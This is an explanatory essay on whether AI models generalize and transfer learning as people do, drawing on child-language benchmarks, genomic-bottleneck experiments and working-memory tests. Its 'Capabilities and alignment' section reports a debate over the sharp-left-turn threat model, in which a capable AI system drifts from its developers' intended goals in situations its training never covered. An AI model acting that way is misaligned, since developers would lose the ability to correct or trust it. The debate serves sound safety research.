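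The proportion of relevant text may matter as well as the amount. When Yang and colleagues removed the sentences that revealed the other rules, the transformers did better on "wanna", rising from 65% to 78% at 10 million words and from 75% to 85% at 50 million. This is possibly because the removal took out many ordinary questions, so a larger share of the remaining questions contained the word. But an older type of network, the LSTM, did worse after the same removal, so this explanation is uncertain.

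Repeating text doesn't have the same benefit. Lampinen cites work showing that removing duplicates from a training corpus substantially improves the model. He also cites a study by Misra and Mahowald in which the variety of words filling a rare construction affected how well models generalized its grammar. He argues that some of what people credit to the quantity of data is due to its diversity, which larger datasets also have more of.

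These results partly support the narrow prediction. Like a chess master, a model relies on a great many examples and does badly where it has had few. A forecaster should expect gaps wherever people write little, even in a model trained on trillions of words. But one contraction in some small models is weak evidence for such a general claim, and the gap can close. GPT-5.4, a much larger and more recent OpenAI model, scored over 90% on every type of sentence in the benchmark.

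### What text leaves out

Lampinen objects to the whole comparison. He accepts that language models have read far more varied text than earlier models of language learning, but says their training data still lack much of the diversity of human experience. Children learn language from sound, which carries much more information than written words, along with gestures, shared attention and objects. Earlier work by Hill, Lampinen and others suggests that this richer experience matters. They taught some simulated agents to classify objects by interacting with a three-dimensional environment, and taught others the same tasks with flat images of it. The agents in the three-dimensional environment were much better at understanding new combinations of familiar words.

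If he is right, a model's experience covers many subjects but is narrow in other ways, and the sharing premise would be sounder for physical and social tasks than for written ones. Training on text may help a model with a stiff bicycle chain about as little as studying Latin helps a schoolchild with geometry. A few afternoons in a workshop would be closer to the task than anything in the trillions of tokens.

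Experiments on language have so far given this objection little support. *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input* (2024) added images to a model's training and found no reliable improvement on tests of grammar, understanding or generalization. Entrants in a competition to train models on small datasets have also struggled to combine vision and language efficiently, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*. And blind children still learn to speak. Futrell and Mahowald think critics understate how rich text is, since online writing often approximates conversation, including through emoji.

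But the researchers who added images concluded only that present methods fail to benefit from them. All these findings also concern language, where text should be the best substitute for experience. They provide little evidence about whether a model that has only read about repairs could carry one out.

### Training on a child's share of words

Another objection is that models may not need so much text. If a model given only as many words as a child hears could learn whatever a child learns, the size of training corpora would poorly explain how people and networks differ. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from 10 million or 100 million words. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) estimates that children hear the smaller amount in their first two to five years and the larger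 amount by about age twelve. *BabyLM Turns 4* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) invited entries for the fourth competition, which has a new multilingual track.

Children learn language from far less data than models do, and this gap motivated the BabyLM Challenge. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that the best entries built their own training sets or used new architectures or training objectives. Scores also correlated strongly with the amount of computation used in training, which suggests that more computation can partly make up for having little text.

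Grammar is a good place to compare models with children because of the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous. Children reliably learn the right grammatical rules even though the sentences they hear are compatible with many wrong ones. Chomsky concluded that they must be born with knowledge that rules out the wrong ones. The argument depends heavily on how rarely children hear sentences that would rule them out, and estimates differ widely. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) recounts how Pullum and Scholz used the *Wall Street Journal* to estimate about 7,500 such sentences in three years. Sampson searched a British collection that included conversations between parents and children and found about one every ten days, or roughly 110 in three years.

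Yang and colleagues designed their benchmark to test the argument. They chose training sets of 10, 30 and 50 million words because estimates of what a child has heard by age five range from about 6 million to 60 million. They tested four constructions: "herself", "wanna", yes/no questions, where the speaker has to move the right verb to the front ("Is the man who is tall happy?"), and islands, which are parts of a sentence that a question word can't be moved out of. A speaker can ask "Who did she thank after meeting Tom?" but not "Who did she thank Tom after meeting?"

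The table gives the percentage of pairs that the transformers got right after training on child-like text. Chance is 50%. For the three smaller sizes, the text leaves out the revealing sentences.

| Construction | 10M words | 30M | 50M | 100M | GPT-2 (40 GB) | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68 | 72 | 72 | 82 | 95 | One type: 55 at age 3–4, 93 at 4–5 |
| Yes/no questions | 56 | 55 | 54 | 52 | 79 | 38 at about 3–4½, 80 at 4½–6 |
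| "Herself" and "himself" | 53 | 58 | 65 | 73 | 78 | 58 at 4, 89 at 6 |
| "Wanna" | 78 | 70 | 85 | 92 | 44 | Judgments like adults' by about 4 |

After training on 10 million words, the models scored above chance on all four constructions, although their training data contained no revealing sentences. This is evidence against the idea that only inborn grammar could explain such learning. It also counts against one version of the cause premise, in which people transfer little because their experience is small, since children and networks can evidently both generalize somewhat from little experience.

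But the models learned much less than children do from similar amounts of language. Their scores on yes/no questions fell slightly as they were trained on more text, and with 100 million words they were indistinguishable from chance. Five-year-olds, who have probably heard half that many words or fewer, get most of these questions right. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the children had to produce sentences or act them out, while the models only had to rate one sentence as more probable than another. Still, Yang and colleagues conclude that children learn most of these constructions more efficiently, and the other results in the table support that conclusion.

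The comparison also depends on how well the training data represents a child's experience. Yang and colleagues used film subtitles, transcribed conversations, simple encyclopedia articles and children's stories written by AI, because nobody has a full record of what any child heard. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) trained models on recordings from children's homes, which contained only 4.67 million words in total and about 100,000 per child. *Baby Scale* (2026), which used recordings from the same project, concluded that the composition and coverage of a child's input matter as well as its quantity. A model that fails when trained on such a sample might have done better if trained on everything the child heard.

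Grammar is also a small part of what forecasters care about. Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human-like amounts of data produce at best incoherent text and can't learn new tasks from their input, whereas a child who has heard comparatively little language can learn a new board game at school. He noted one promising exception, small models that showed surprising competence after training on simple AI-written stories. Models can therefore learn some grammar from little text, but the difference in breadth remains, because the wide abilities that make models worth forecasting have so far come with enormous amounts of text.

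Children still learn better than these networks when both get the same amount of language, so they must have something that helps them learn and that the networks lack. Yang and colleagues tested some candidates in models trained on 10 million words. One group of models first practised on an artificial language of nested brackets, another received information about the grammatical structure of each sentence, and a third began with a strong bias toward recent words, which relaxed during training to imitate a child's growing memory. The second and third groups did better on general tests of grammar, but none of the changes helped consistently with the four constructions that children find easy. Frank suggests that rich sensory experience and social interaction in conversation may explain part of children's advantage, and that evolution may have shaped their minds before they hear their first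 word.

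## The genomic bottleneck and what a trained model inherits

If evolution prepares children's minds for learning, as Frank suggests, it must do so through the genome, which is far too small to specify each of the brain's connections individually. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, named this gap the genomic bottleneck and built an artificial version to test how much ability can pass through it and whether compressing an ability makes it more useful for new tasks.

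Networks face no such limit when one version passes its abilities to the next. A developer who fine-tunes a model starts with a copy of every weight, as if a child were born with all her mother's synapses (the connections between neurons) already set. One argument holds that this difference explains why people are such general learners. The genome has no room for detailed knowledge, so evolution had to pass on a compact ability to learn, whereas training can write knowledge directly into a network's weights. If that is right, the sharing premise of the wide prediction fails, because networks lack the constraint that made people general learners.

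### How much fits in a genome

Each position in a strand of DNA holds one of four chemical letters and so carries two bits of information. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* has about 10⁸ positions, or 2 × 10⁸ bits. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection needs 302², or about 9 × 10⁴ bits. The genome could hold that table more than 2,000 times.

The human genome is far too small to list every connection in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Shuvaev and colleagues put the genome at about 10⁹ bits and the cortex at about 10¹⁰ neurons, and they estimate that a list of the connections would take at least 10¹⁵ bits. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Picking out one neuron among 10¹⁰ takes about 33 bits, so if each neuron connects to 3,000 others, naming all the targets takes 10¹⁰ × 3,000 × 33, or about 10¹⁵ bits. That is a million times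 the size of the genome, or about 170,000 times if all three billion positions count at two bits each. The true gap is wider, because the genome also has to specify the rest of the body.

So the genome must hold rules for making connections instead of a list of the connections. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbors" can lay out a grid of any size. Other rules link cells that carry matching molecules on their surfaces. Rules like these easily produce repeated modules, such as those in the retina, but animals also have quite specific innate behaviors, like spiders building webs and rats fearing the smell of foxes.

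### Growing a large network from a small one

Shuvaev and colleagues used two kinds of network. The p-network (for phenotype, an organism's traits) does the task. The g-network (for genome) is far smaller, and its only function is to produce the p-network's weights.

Each neuron in the p-network has a binary label, ten digits long in the simplest experiment. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every connected pair gives all the connection strengths in the p-network. A thousand neurons need labels of ten digits and a million need only twenty, so a small g-network can, in principle, describe a very large p-network.

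Training alternates between the two:

1. Train the p-network on the task for a short time, starting from random weights. In the simplest experiment, this took 10,000 images.
2. Train the g-network to reproduce the p-network's new weights from the neurons' labels. It is too small to match them all exactly, so it has to find patterns in them.
3. Overwrite the p-network's weights with the g-network's approximations, then return to the first step.

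They ran this cycle 500 times. With a nine-layer network, they had to phase in the overwriting, because a p-network generated directly from an untrained g-network did not learn at all. At the end, they generated a p-network from the g-network and tested it on new images with no further training.

The goal, as a formula, is to make J as small as possible:

J = E₀(G) + λH(G)

G is the g-network, E₀(G) is the error its p-network makes before any training, and H(G) is the size of the genome, measured by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the g-network. The constant λ sets how much extra error is acceptable to save a parameter. In practice, they chose a genome size and then reduced the error as far as they could.

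### Results on images and games

The simplest task was recognizing handwritten digits. The p-network had 636,010 parameters, and ordinary training raised its accuracy from 10%, which is chance, to about 98%. A set of g-networks with 1,973 parameters in total generated a p-network that scored 94% with no training of its own. The next task was classifying color photographs of ten kinds of things, such as cats and airplanes, using a p-network with about 1.4 million parameters.

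| Images | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Digits | 470-fold | 91% | 98% |
| Digits | 1,038-fold | About 80% | 98% |
| Photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| Photographs | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

Some of this compression is easy, because networks usually have more weights than they need. Shuvaev and colleagues note that a standard method of deleting unimportant weights can remove 90% of them with very little loss. But the arrangement of the generated weights mattered. When they shuffled the digit network's weights, its accuracy fell to chance, although the shuffled network then learned much faster than one with ordinary random weights.

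They hoped that compression would keep the digit network's most general features, and there were signs that it had. The compressed network's weights resembled edge detectors, which are useful for almost any picture, while the uncompressed network's weights looked more like templates for particular digits. But when they trained the compressed network on images of clothing in the same format, it learned slightly more slowly than a network starting from random weights, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. They suspect that recognizing digits is too easy to require any general knowledge of images.

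The photographs gave better results. Ordinary transfer, which copies all the weights of a network trained on photographs and continues training on house numbers, cut the training time from about 20 passes through the images to one. A compressed network did just as well with roughly a hundredth as many parameters. When only the first of the nine layers was transferred and the rest were left random, the compressed version did better, reaching 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a directly copied layer. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch, probably because those layers had specialized in recognizing objects such as cats and airplanes.

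The advantage from compression therefore appeared only when most of the network was random, and transferring that way works less well than copying the whole network. On the photographs, compression gave the network a head start but did not make it learn faster. Its accuracy started further along an ordinary network's learning curve and then followed that curve.

The most striking result came from a reinforcement learning simulation in which a two-legged "cheetah" earned reward for moving forward quickly. Networks trained in the ordinary way often found odd solutions, such as tumbling on their heads or sliding along on their backs, while compressed networks learned only to run normally. Shuvaev and colleagues then raised gravity by 50%. The compressed networks did badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts. The uncompressed ones recovered much more slowly because they had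 to abandon their odd solutions. Here a limit on size improved transfer, but the cheetah's network had only 6,092 parameters and was compressed 4.9-fold, far less than a millionfold.

In two video games, networks compressed 492-fold played almost as well as fully trained ones, and in one of the games this held up to about 3,500-fold compression. The brain's compression ratio is at least fifty times higher than that.

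### Does a bottleneck favor learning over knowledge?

A genome with limited room keeps what stays useful over many generations. The location of a water hole is useful only until the water dries up, but the ability to remember where water is helps in every valley. So the genome should mostly encode ways of learning, drives and rough wiring, and each animal should learn local facts from experience. A network with plenty of weights has room for local facts too, so nothing forces training to favor the ability to learn over them.

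The experiments support this argument only in part. The results with the cheetah and the house numbers suggest that compression can remove solutions that work only in one setting. But the digit network kept a specific skill in fewer than 2,000 numbers, so heavy compression can still preserve a good deal of content. The experiments also could not have produced a better way of learning, because the g-network determined only the starting weights and the learning procedure stayed the same. Shuvaev and colleagues list evolving the starting weights and the learning procedure together as a possible extension.

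They also explain why evolution might favor finished skills over learning. In their simple model of a population, an animal's chance of being alive shrinks at each step by the factor

1 − α(1 − c)

where c is its current accuracy at some task and α is how much the task matters to survival. If α is 0.1, a newborn with 94% accuracy has a 0.6% chance of dying in the first step and one with 10% accuracy has a 9% chance. Over several dozen generations, the animals that start out competent replace the ones that have to learn. The model fits spiders better than people, and they acknowledge that it doesn't explain why many young mammals are helpless for so long.

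The experiment also differs from biology because what the p-network learns flows back into the g-network every round. This resembles the inheritance of acquired traits that Lamarck proposed, and real genomes don't work that way. Shuvaev and colleagues reply that natural selection can reach a similar result indirectly, because if learning a skill quickly is an advantage, mutations that supply part of the skill at birth will spread. That takes many generations, and the skill has to stay useful throughout.

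Even if the bottleneck made people general learners, it doesn't explain why practice transfers so little. It limits what a person inherits but has no effect on what she stores afterward. An adult who memorizes chess positions changes her synapses directly, much as fine-tuning changes a network's weights. The weak far transfer in the training experiments must have some other cause, and a forecaster can't infer from a network's lack of a bottleneck that practice will transfer better or worse in it.

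### Pressure toward simplicity in ordinary training

Networks are not entirely free to store whatever they like, either. Most developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training:

w ← (1 − ηd)w − ηg

Here w is a weight, g is the direction in which the loss rises, η is the step size and d is the strength of the decay. If η is 0.0001 and d is 0.1, each step shrinks the weight by one part in 100,000, and a weight that the training data never pushes back up loses about 63% of its value over 100,000 steps. A detail that appears once therefore tends to fade, while a recurring pattern survives. But weight decay penalizes the size of weights, not the complexity of their arrangement, so a network can still hold a great deal of unrelated detail in many small weights. A g-network has to produce all its weights from the same few numbers.

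Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights in training, is also biased toward simple solutions. Suppose a network has two weights and one training example, which requires only that the weights add up to 2. Weights of 2 and 0 would fit, and so would 5 and −3. If both weights start at 0, gradient descent moves them by equal amounts at every step and stops at 1 and 1, which has the smallest sum of squares of any pair that fits. The weights end up small because of where the procedure starts and how it moves.

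However, a simple solution does not always transfer. A network learning to tell cows from camels may learn to detect grass and sand, because they are easier to detect than the animals, and then fail on a cow at the beach. Gradient descent also produced the cheetah that slid on its back, so whatever bias the procedure has toward simplicity did not prevent a solution that worked only under normal gravity.

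The sheer quantity of text imposes a stricter limit. Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with a researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, did the arithmetic for a version of Llama 3, a language model from Meta. It has 70 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. If each weight takes 16 bits, the storage available is

(70 × 10⁹ × 16) / (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.07 bits per token

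A model that gave every actual next token a probability of one half would need one more bit per token to predict the text with certainty. For 15 trillion tokens, that is 15 trillion bits, about 13 times what the weights can hold. The model therefore can't memorize most of its training text, but it can lower its loss further by finding regularities that apply to many passages. Karpathy describes a model's knowledge from training as "a hazy recollection" of internet documents.

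This bottleneck is real, but looser than it seems. If nine tenths of the text were repetition, the model would have about 0.7 bits for each token that isn't a repeat. A model with a trillion weights trained on the same text would have about one bit per token even without any repetition. Even 0.07 bits per token adds up to 140 gigabytes, about a thousand times the 10⁹ bits in Shuvaev and colleagues' estimate of the genome. That is enough to store more than 200,000 books of 100,000 words as plain text.

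The two bottlenecks also favor different things. A gene has to be useful to animals in many generations and places, whereas a weight only has to help predict the text. So training may well store a famous date that appears in thousands of documents in preference to a way of reasoning that people rarely write down. This is consistent with the trouble that small models had with "wanna" when they trained on Wikipedia. Networks do face some pressure toward general solutions, but they have much more room than a genome for knowledge that is common without being general.

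Karpathy told Patel that pretraining does two unrelated things. It gives the model knowledge, and it builds circuits that can do things like learn from the current input. He suspects that the knowledge holds models back, because they rely on it too much and so do poorly on problems unlike anything on the internet. He hopes to keep what he calls the cognitive core and discard much of the rest. Shuvaev and colleagues' cheetah result is mildly encouraging for this idea. Their digit network is a reason for caution, because compression shrank it 322-fold without separating general ability from knowledge of digits.

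### What corresponds to evolution

Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution". In his view, animals are born with a great deal built in, so a newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes. Developers can't run evolution, and instead they train models to imitate documents from the internet. This gives the models enough knowledge and ability for reinforcement learning to build on. He is wary of comparing models with animals because animals come from evolution, a process nobody is running on the models.

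Patel objected that evolution doesn't really supply knowledge. The genome can't hold the state of every synapse, so it passes on something closer to an algorithm for finding knowledge during life, whereas pretraining supplies knowledge as well. Karpathy agreed that there must be dramatic compression and that the genome partly encodes a way of learning. Patel also suggested that pretraining might still resemble evolution in that it teaches a model to learn from its input. A single conversation would then correspond to a person's lifetime.

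Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also works on neuroscience, prefers to compare the genome with the code that defines and trains a network. A person's lifetime corresponds to a training run, and evolution corresponds, at most, to the developers' search for better designs and settings. On this comparison, a network trained from random weights inherits very little, because its training code is usually much smaller than the genome's 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes). So a pretrained model has no bottleneck if its weights count as its inheritance, and a tighter one than a child's if only its code does.

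Soares relies on another comparison when he predicts a sharp left turn. He compares training to evolution and the trained system's thinking to human thought. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher and one of the main critics of this argument, thinks that evolution is a bad guide to AI training and that learning within a lifetime is a better one.

| | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of a person's learning |
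|---|---|---|
| Soares | Training | What the trained system works out for itself |
| Karpathy | Pretraining | The training that follows |
| Byrnes | Developers' search for better code and settings | A whole training run |
| Pope | Nothing that supports a forecast | Training |

If training is like evolution, a trained network is like an early human, with most of its achievements still to come. If training is like a lifetime of learning, the network is more like an educated adult, and its abilities depend mainly on what it was trained on.

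### Is the human leap evidence about AI?

Pope argues that evolution wastes almost everything animals learn. Each generation learns throughout its life and then dies, passing on only small changes in which genes are common. Even at a conservative two updates per second, a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, for each step that evolution takes. Then human culture began to pass some of this learning on. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives each generation, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. On this account, people advanced so quickly because culture preserved some of what they learned, without any sudden improvement in their brains.

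Training a network has no comparable waste to eliminate, because each step builds on the weights left by the previous one. To recreate the human situation, a developer would have to let a system learn for a billion steps, delete nearly all of the result, adjust the starting point slightly and begin again. Researchers have tried milder versions of this, in which one learning process runs inside another. Pope cites one method that used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner learning than on the outer, and later work that got about the same performance with almost no inner learning. Developers do train each new model from scratch, but each one uses so much more computation than the last that reusing earlier training would save relatively little.

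He also argues that humanity became competent in so many fields because it spent generations extending its own training data through science. So he sees no reason to expect a sudden jump in the breadth of an AI system's abilities without a matching extension of its training data. He thinks AI progress could still become very fast, for example if AI systems do AI research or seek out their own data, but not for the reasons that apply to human evolution.

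The logic of his claim that human history is no evidence fits into one line:

odds after = odds before × P(human leap | general tendency to leap) / P(human leap | no general tendency)

How much the human leap raises the odds that learning systems generally tend to leap depends on how likely a human leap would have been without such a tendency. For someone who thinks it would have been very unlikely, the odds rise sharply. Pope thinks that evolution's wastefulness made a human leap nearly certain with or without that tendency, in which case the odds barely change.

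One critic replies that this can't be quite right. If civilization had developed gradually over millions of years, and people had consciously tried to have as many descendants as possible, everyone would have become less worried about a leap in AI, so seeing the opposite must make people more worried. Pope answers that such a world would contradict almost everything he believes about how learning systems gain abilities.

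Both can be right. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% probability of a leap in AI and would lower it to 5% if she found that human history had been gradual. If she was already 99% sure that history would contain a leap, learning that it did raises her estimate only to 30.3%. If she was 60% sure, it rises to about 47%. The size of the update depends on how likely the human leap was once people had brains like theirs, which is a question about prehistory.

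Another critic thinks nobody knows the answer, because culture is too poorly understood. Animals could pass on learning through teaching and imitation long before people did. In two areas of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of neurons fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which looks like substantial machinery for copying. If passing on learning was so valuable and animals already had the means, it is odd that they went so long without the benefits. Perhaps culture was the new thing, a second evolutionary process in which ideas spread from brain to brain and the useful ones accumulated. The critic imagines a species that communicates well but has not yet found the one idea that makes everything else possible. When it does, progress is abrupt, and Pope's calculation of the rate at which learning passes between generations would not have predicted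 it.

A commenter defended Pope by arguing that channels older than speech carry very little. On this view, imitation can pass on how to do something but not why it works, and only speech gives the next generation enough to improve on it. That seems a reasonable guess about what made human culture different, but it doesn't establish that the leap was inevitable, as Pope's argument requires.

One critic also questions his premise that training keeps what a network learns. A person who learns a theorem can tell someone else, who can use it right away, whereas training a model on the same theorem may only make it somewhat more likely to reproduce the steps. The critic cites models that learned "A is B" from their training text and then could not answer questions that required "B is A". Others pointed out that people have the same trouble. A student who practises recalling the definitions of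 technical terms often can't recall the terms from their definitions until she has practised that too. So training does preserve learning from one step to the next, but perhaps not always in a form that the model can apply to a new question.

### Capabilities and alignment

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions, but he thinks Pope left out much of what made people so capable. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data. Byrnes attributes this to a loop in which people generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them without limit. Pope's account of culture is mostly about how ideas arise and spread, and less about how people select the good ones.

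Selecting good ideas is easy to automate for some tasks. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself chess by playing against itself, and the rules of chess determine who has won. Programs can also check formal mathematical proofs. Economics, law and military strategy have no similar test, and people who make progress in them rely heavily on their own sense of whether an idea holds together. In 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models could not run the whole loop to any significant degree. They could spot a mistake in the middle of an answer but couldn't permanently correct their beliefs, because their weights were frozen. He thinks that future systems will run the loop in any domain, and that this transition, which may take a few years, is the real counterpart of the human leap.

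He uses this to reconstruct the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment (a system's pursuit of what its developers intend). Soares expects a sharp left turn to go wrong in this way.

Byrnes imagines a designer named Ev, who created humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to spread their genes. She couldn't make them want that directly, so she gave them simpler drives, such as a taste for sugar, an aversion to pain and an interest in new places. These drives worked well when she tested them in Africa. When she returns today, people still have the drives but satisfy them with ice cream and video games. They also use birth control and take drugs to reduce their appetite, and almost nobody spends their savings on becoming a sperm donor.

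Ev's creations got better at nearly everything because their loop selects ideas that work, whether or not those ideas serve what Ev wanted. Each new invention also gave people options she had never tested, so the gap between their drives and her purpose kept growing. Byrnes fears that an AI system that could run the loop by itself would surprise its developers in the same way. Training might make it obedient in familiar situations, but it would then discover ideas and options that its training never covered.

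Pope thinks this misreads human history. Every person's brain learns from scratch from the world around it, so an ancient hunter and a modern office worker are two separate training runs on different data, not one system that evolution trained in ancient Africa and then released into the modern world. Their different behavior is therefore not an example of a trained system going wrong in a new setting. A model with frozen weights, by contrast, can face situations its training didn't cover, and human evolution has no close counterpart to that.

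Others argue that alignment should generalize further than capabilities. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes notes that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. A model that has learned human preferences from text and feedback could likewise have sound preferences about technologies that nobody has invented. On this view, human preferences are among the easiest things for a model to learn, and it will learn them long before it becomes dangerous.

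Byrnes accepts that developers have advantages that Ev lacked. They can test systems before release, examine their internal workings and supervise them, whereas she left people alone for 100,000 years. But he doubts that good behavior in current models settles the question, because he thinks they have not yet made the transition that would test it. Pope replies to similar arguments that methods for making models behave have generally kept working as developers changed the models' size, architecture and training, even though the developers put little effort into preserving those methods. That record is stronger evidence about changes people make to models than about a system that changes its own ideas. The history of human evolution can't supply the missing evidence, because nobody in the dispute has shown which parts of that history a trained network would repeat.

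## Architecture: shared weights, brain areas and working memory

Brains and networks also differ in structure, and some of people's trouble with transfer may come from the brain's limits. People overlook useful analogies, learn badly when a task overloads them, and perform worse when they do two tasks at once than when they do each alone. If brain structure causes these limits, the narrow prediction's premise about cause may depend on a feature that networks lack.

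### How a transformer computes

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each token of its input. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each vector. A feed-forward network then processes each vector separately and adds the result to that vector. After the last layer, the final token's vector is used to compute the probabilities for the next token.

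To apply attention at token i, the network computes a score s(i, j) for token i itself and for every earlier token j, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k))

An attention head averages the information from earlier tokens in proportion to their weights. If three tokens have scores of 5, 1 and 1, the softmax gives them weights of about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, so nearly all the information comes from the first. The vectors for earlier tokens don't fade, so a name from 50,000 words ago is still available in full.

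A language model processes poems, tax forms and proofs with the same layers. Training adjusts the weights in all of these layers to reduce a single measure of error, the loss. To calculate how a weight in an early layer affects the loss, the training program multiplies the weight's effect on its layer's output by that output's effect on the next layer, and so on up to the loss. Training on tax forms can therefore change weights that the model also uses for poems.

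### How the cortex differs

The cortex has areas with different jobs. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) describes separate networks of areas for language, for reasoning about other people's minds and for intuitions about physical objects. A "multiple demand" network supports arithmetic, logic and reading computer code. Nerve fibers link distant areas, but many of a neuron's connections are to nearby neurons.

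Learning also seems to be more local in the brain than in neural networks. A synapse changes largely according to the activity of the two neurons it joins and chemical signals, such as dopamine, that reach many synapses at once. Neural network training calculates each weight's share of the error. Neuroscientists haven't established that the brain can do the same for each synapse, though some have proposed ways it might come close.

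People can also hold only a few items in mind at once. A well-known estimate by the psychologist Nelson Cowan is about four.

### Overlooked analogies

In 1980 Gick and Holyoak asked people how to destroy a stomach tumor with radiation without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. The participants had already read a story about a general who split his army into small groups that converged on a target. According to *Emergence is Overrated* (2026), everyone solved the problem in one experiment after the researchers told them to use the story, and 76% found complete or partial solutions in another. Without that instruction, many people never connected the story to the problem.

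*Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) notes that the analogies people think of unprompted often share only surface features with the problem, so a story about an army is unlikely to come to mind when someone is working on a problem about radiation. Brain structure might contribute. If knowledge of battles and knowledge of medicine depend on different connections, and synapses change mainly when the neurons they join are active together, a person may not link the two until she happens to think of both at once.

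A transformer avoids part of this problem. If the general's story is in its input, attention can reach every word of it while the model works on the tumor problem. But *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) points out that a model usually has to find its analogies in what it learned from training data, which attention can't search because it reaches only the current input.

A model can fail to apply an analogy correctly even when the relevant examples are in its input. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion weights. In one task, the models had to infer a hidden rule from pairs of related words and apply it to a new pair. They got only about half of these problems right, and did worse when the prompt also contained similar-looking pairs that followed a different rule. A forecaster can expect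 a model to lose track of a relevant example less often than a person does, but the model may still apply it incorrectly.

### Memory for text

Models are far better than people at remembering what they have just read. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) describes comparisons on texts with repeated passages, where models gave the repeated words probabilities close to one and people predicted them less accurately. People also tend to accept sentences such as "The keys on the table is rusty", because the nearby "table" interferes with "keys". Models make this mistake much less often.

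Memory limits explain part of the difference between people and language models. Newer models predict text better than earlier ones but are worse at predicting how long people spend reading each word. In several studies, restricting a model's access to earlier words made its predictions match human reading times better.

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, holds that a badly presented problem uses up capacity that a person needs for solving it and learning from it. Gupta and colleagues tested whether bad presentation also affects models that retain every word, by putting several problems in one prompt and shuffling the statements. The shuffled prompts still contained all the information needed to solve the problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five models.

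| Task | In order | Shuffled within each problem | Shuffled across problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math word problems | 89.5 | 76.3 | 55.1 |
| Chains of linked facts | 97.9 | 95.4 | 83.7 |
| Analogies | 49.7 | 29.0 | 18.5 |

So models do suffer from something like cognitive load, although these were small models and larger ones may cope better.

### Limits on using what is in the input

Psychologists often measure working memory with the N-back test. A person sees a series of letters and has to say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. People get much worse as N grows, and they often fall for lures, which are repeats at almost the right distance. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave the test to 15 models with up to 14 billion weights and scored them by their sensitivity:

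d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, and guessing gives a d′ of zero. The median d′ fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.52 at N = 6. A hit rate of 90% with 10% false alarms would give a d′ of about 2.56, and 60% with 40% would give about 0.51. At N = 2, the typical model labeled 79% of the nearest lures as matches, but only 4% of other non-matching letters.

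Researchers reported that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, had a working-memory capacity of about three items, similar to people's. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) objected that weaker models may misunderstand the task and compare each letter with the wrong one. Gong checked for this and found that a different N, the number of letters to look back, fitted the answers better in only 14 of 90 cases.

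Every letter was still in the models' input, so nothing had faded from memory. When a model missed a match, the parts of the network most important for the task had usually attended to the right letter. A simple classifier that Gong trained on the network's internal vectors could tell matches from lures almost perfectly, even though the models' own answers barely distinguished them. Gong then partly erased the identities of all the other letters from those vectors, and the median d′ rose by 0.60. Making attention more selective raised it by only 0.05. The limit therefore came mostly from interference between letters when the model made its decision. Some psychologists explain the limits of human working memory in the same way, but the human test can't show directly whether a person retrieved the wrong letter or misused the right one.

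In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) found that old values interfere with models' recall of the latest ones, in a task that people do well. They gave models a long stream of text that repeatedly updated the word assigned to each of 46 categories, then asked for the latest word in each. Medium-sized models scored perfectly with few updates, but with 400 updates per category, all but one of them scored 0%. Larger models did better, while the amount of text a model could accept made no significant difference. Old values also interfere with people's memory, but beyond a certain point, adding more does little further harm.

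Counting is harder still for models. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items and asked how many there were. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it usually gave the exact answer. The median was 50 items and the best was 627. Median capacity rose only 1.6-fold across models from successive years, while the median amount of text they could accept grew about 80-fold. Extended reasoning used 224 times as many tokens but didn't help the typical model. A person with a pencil could count the items by making a mark for each one.

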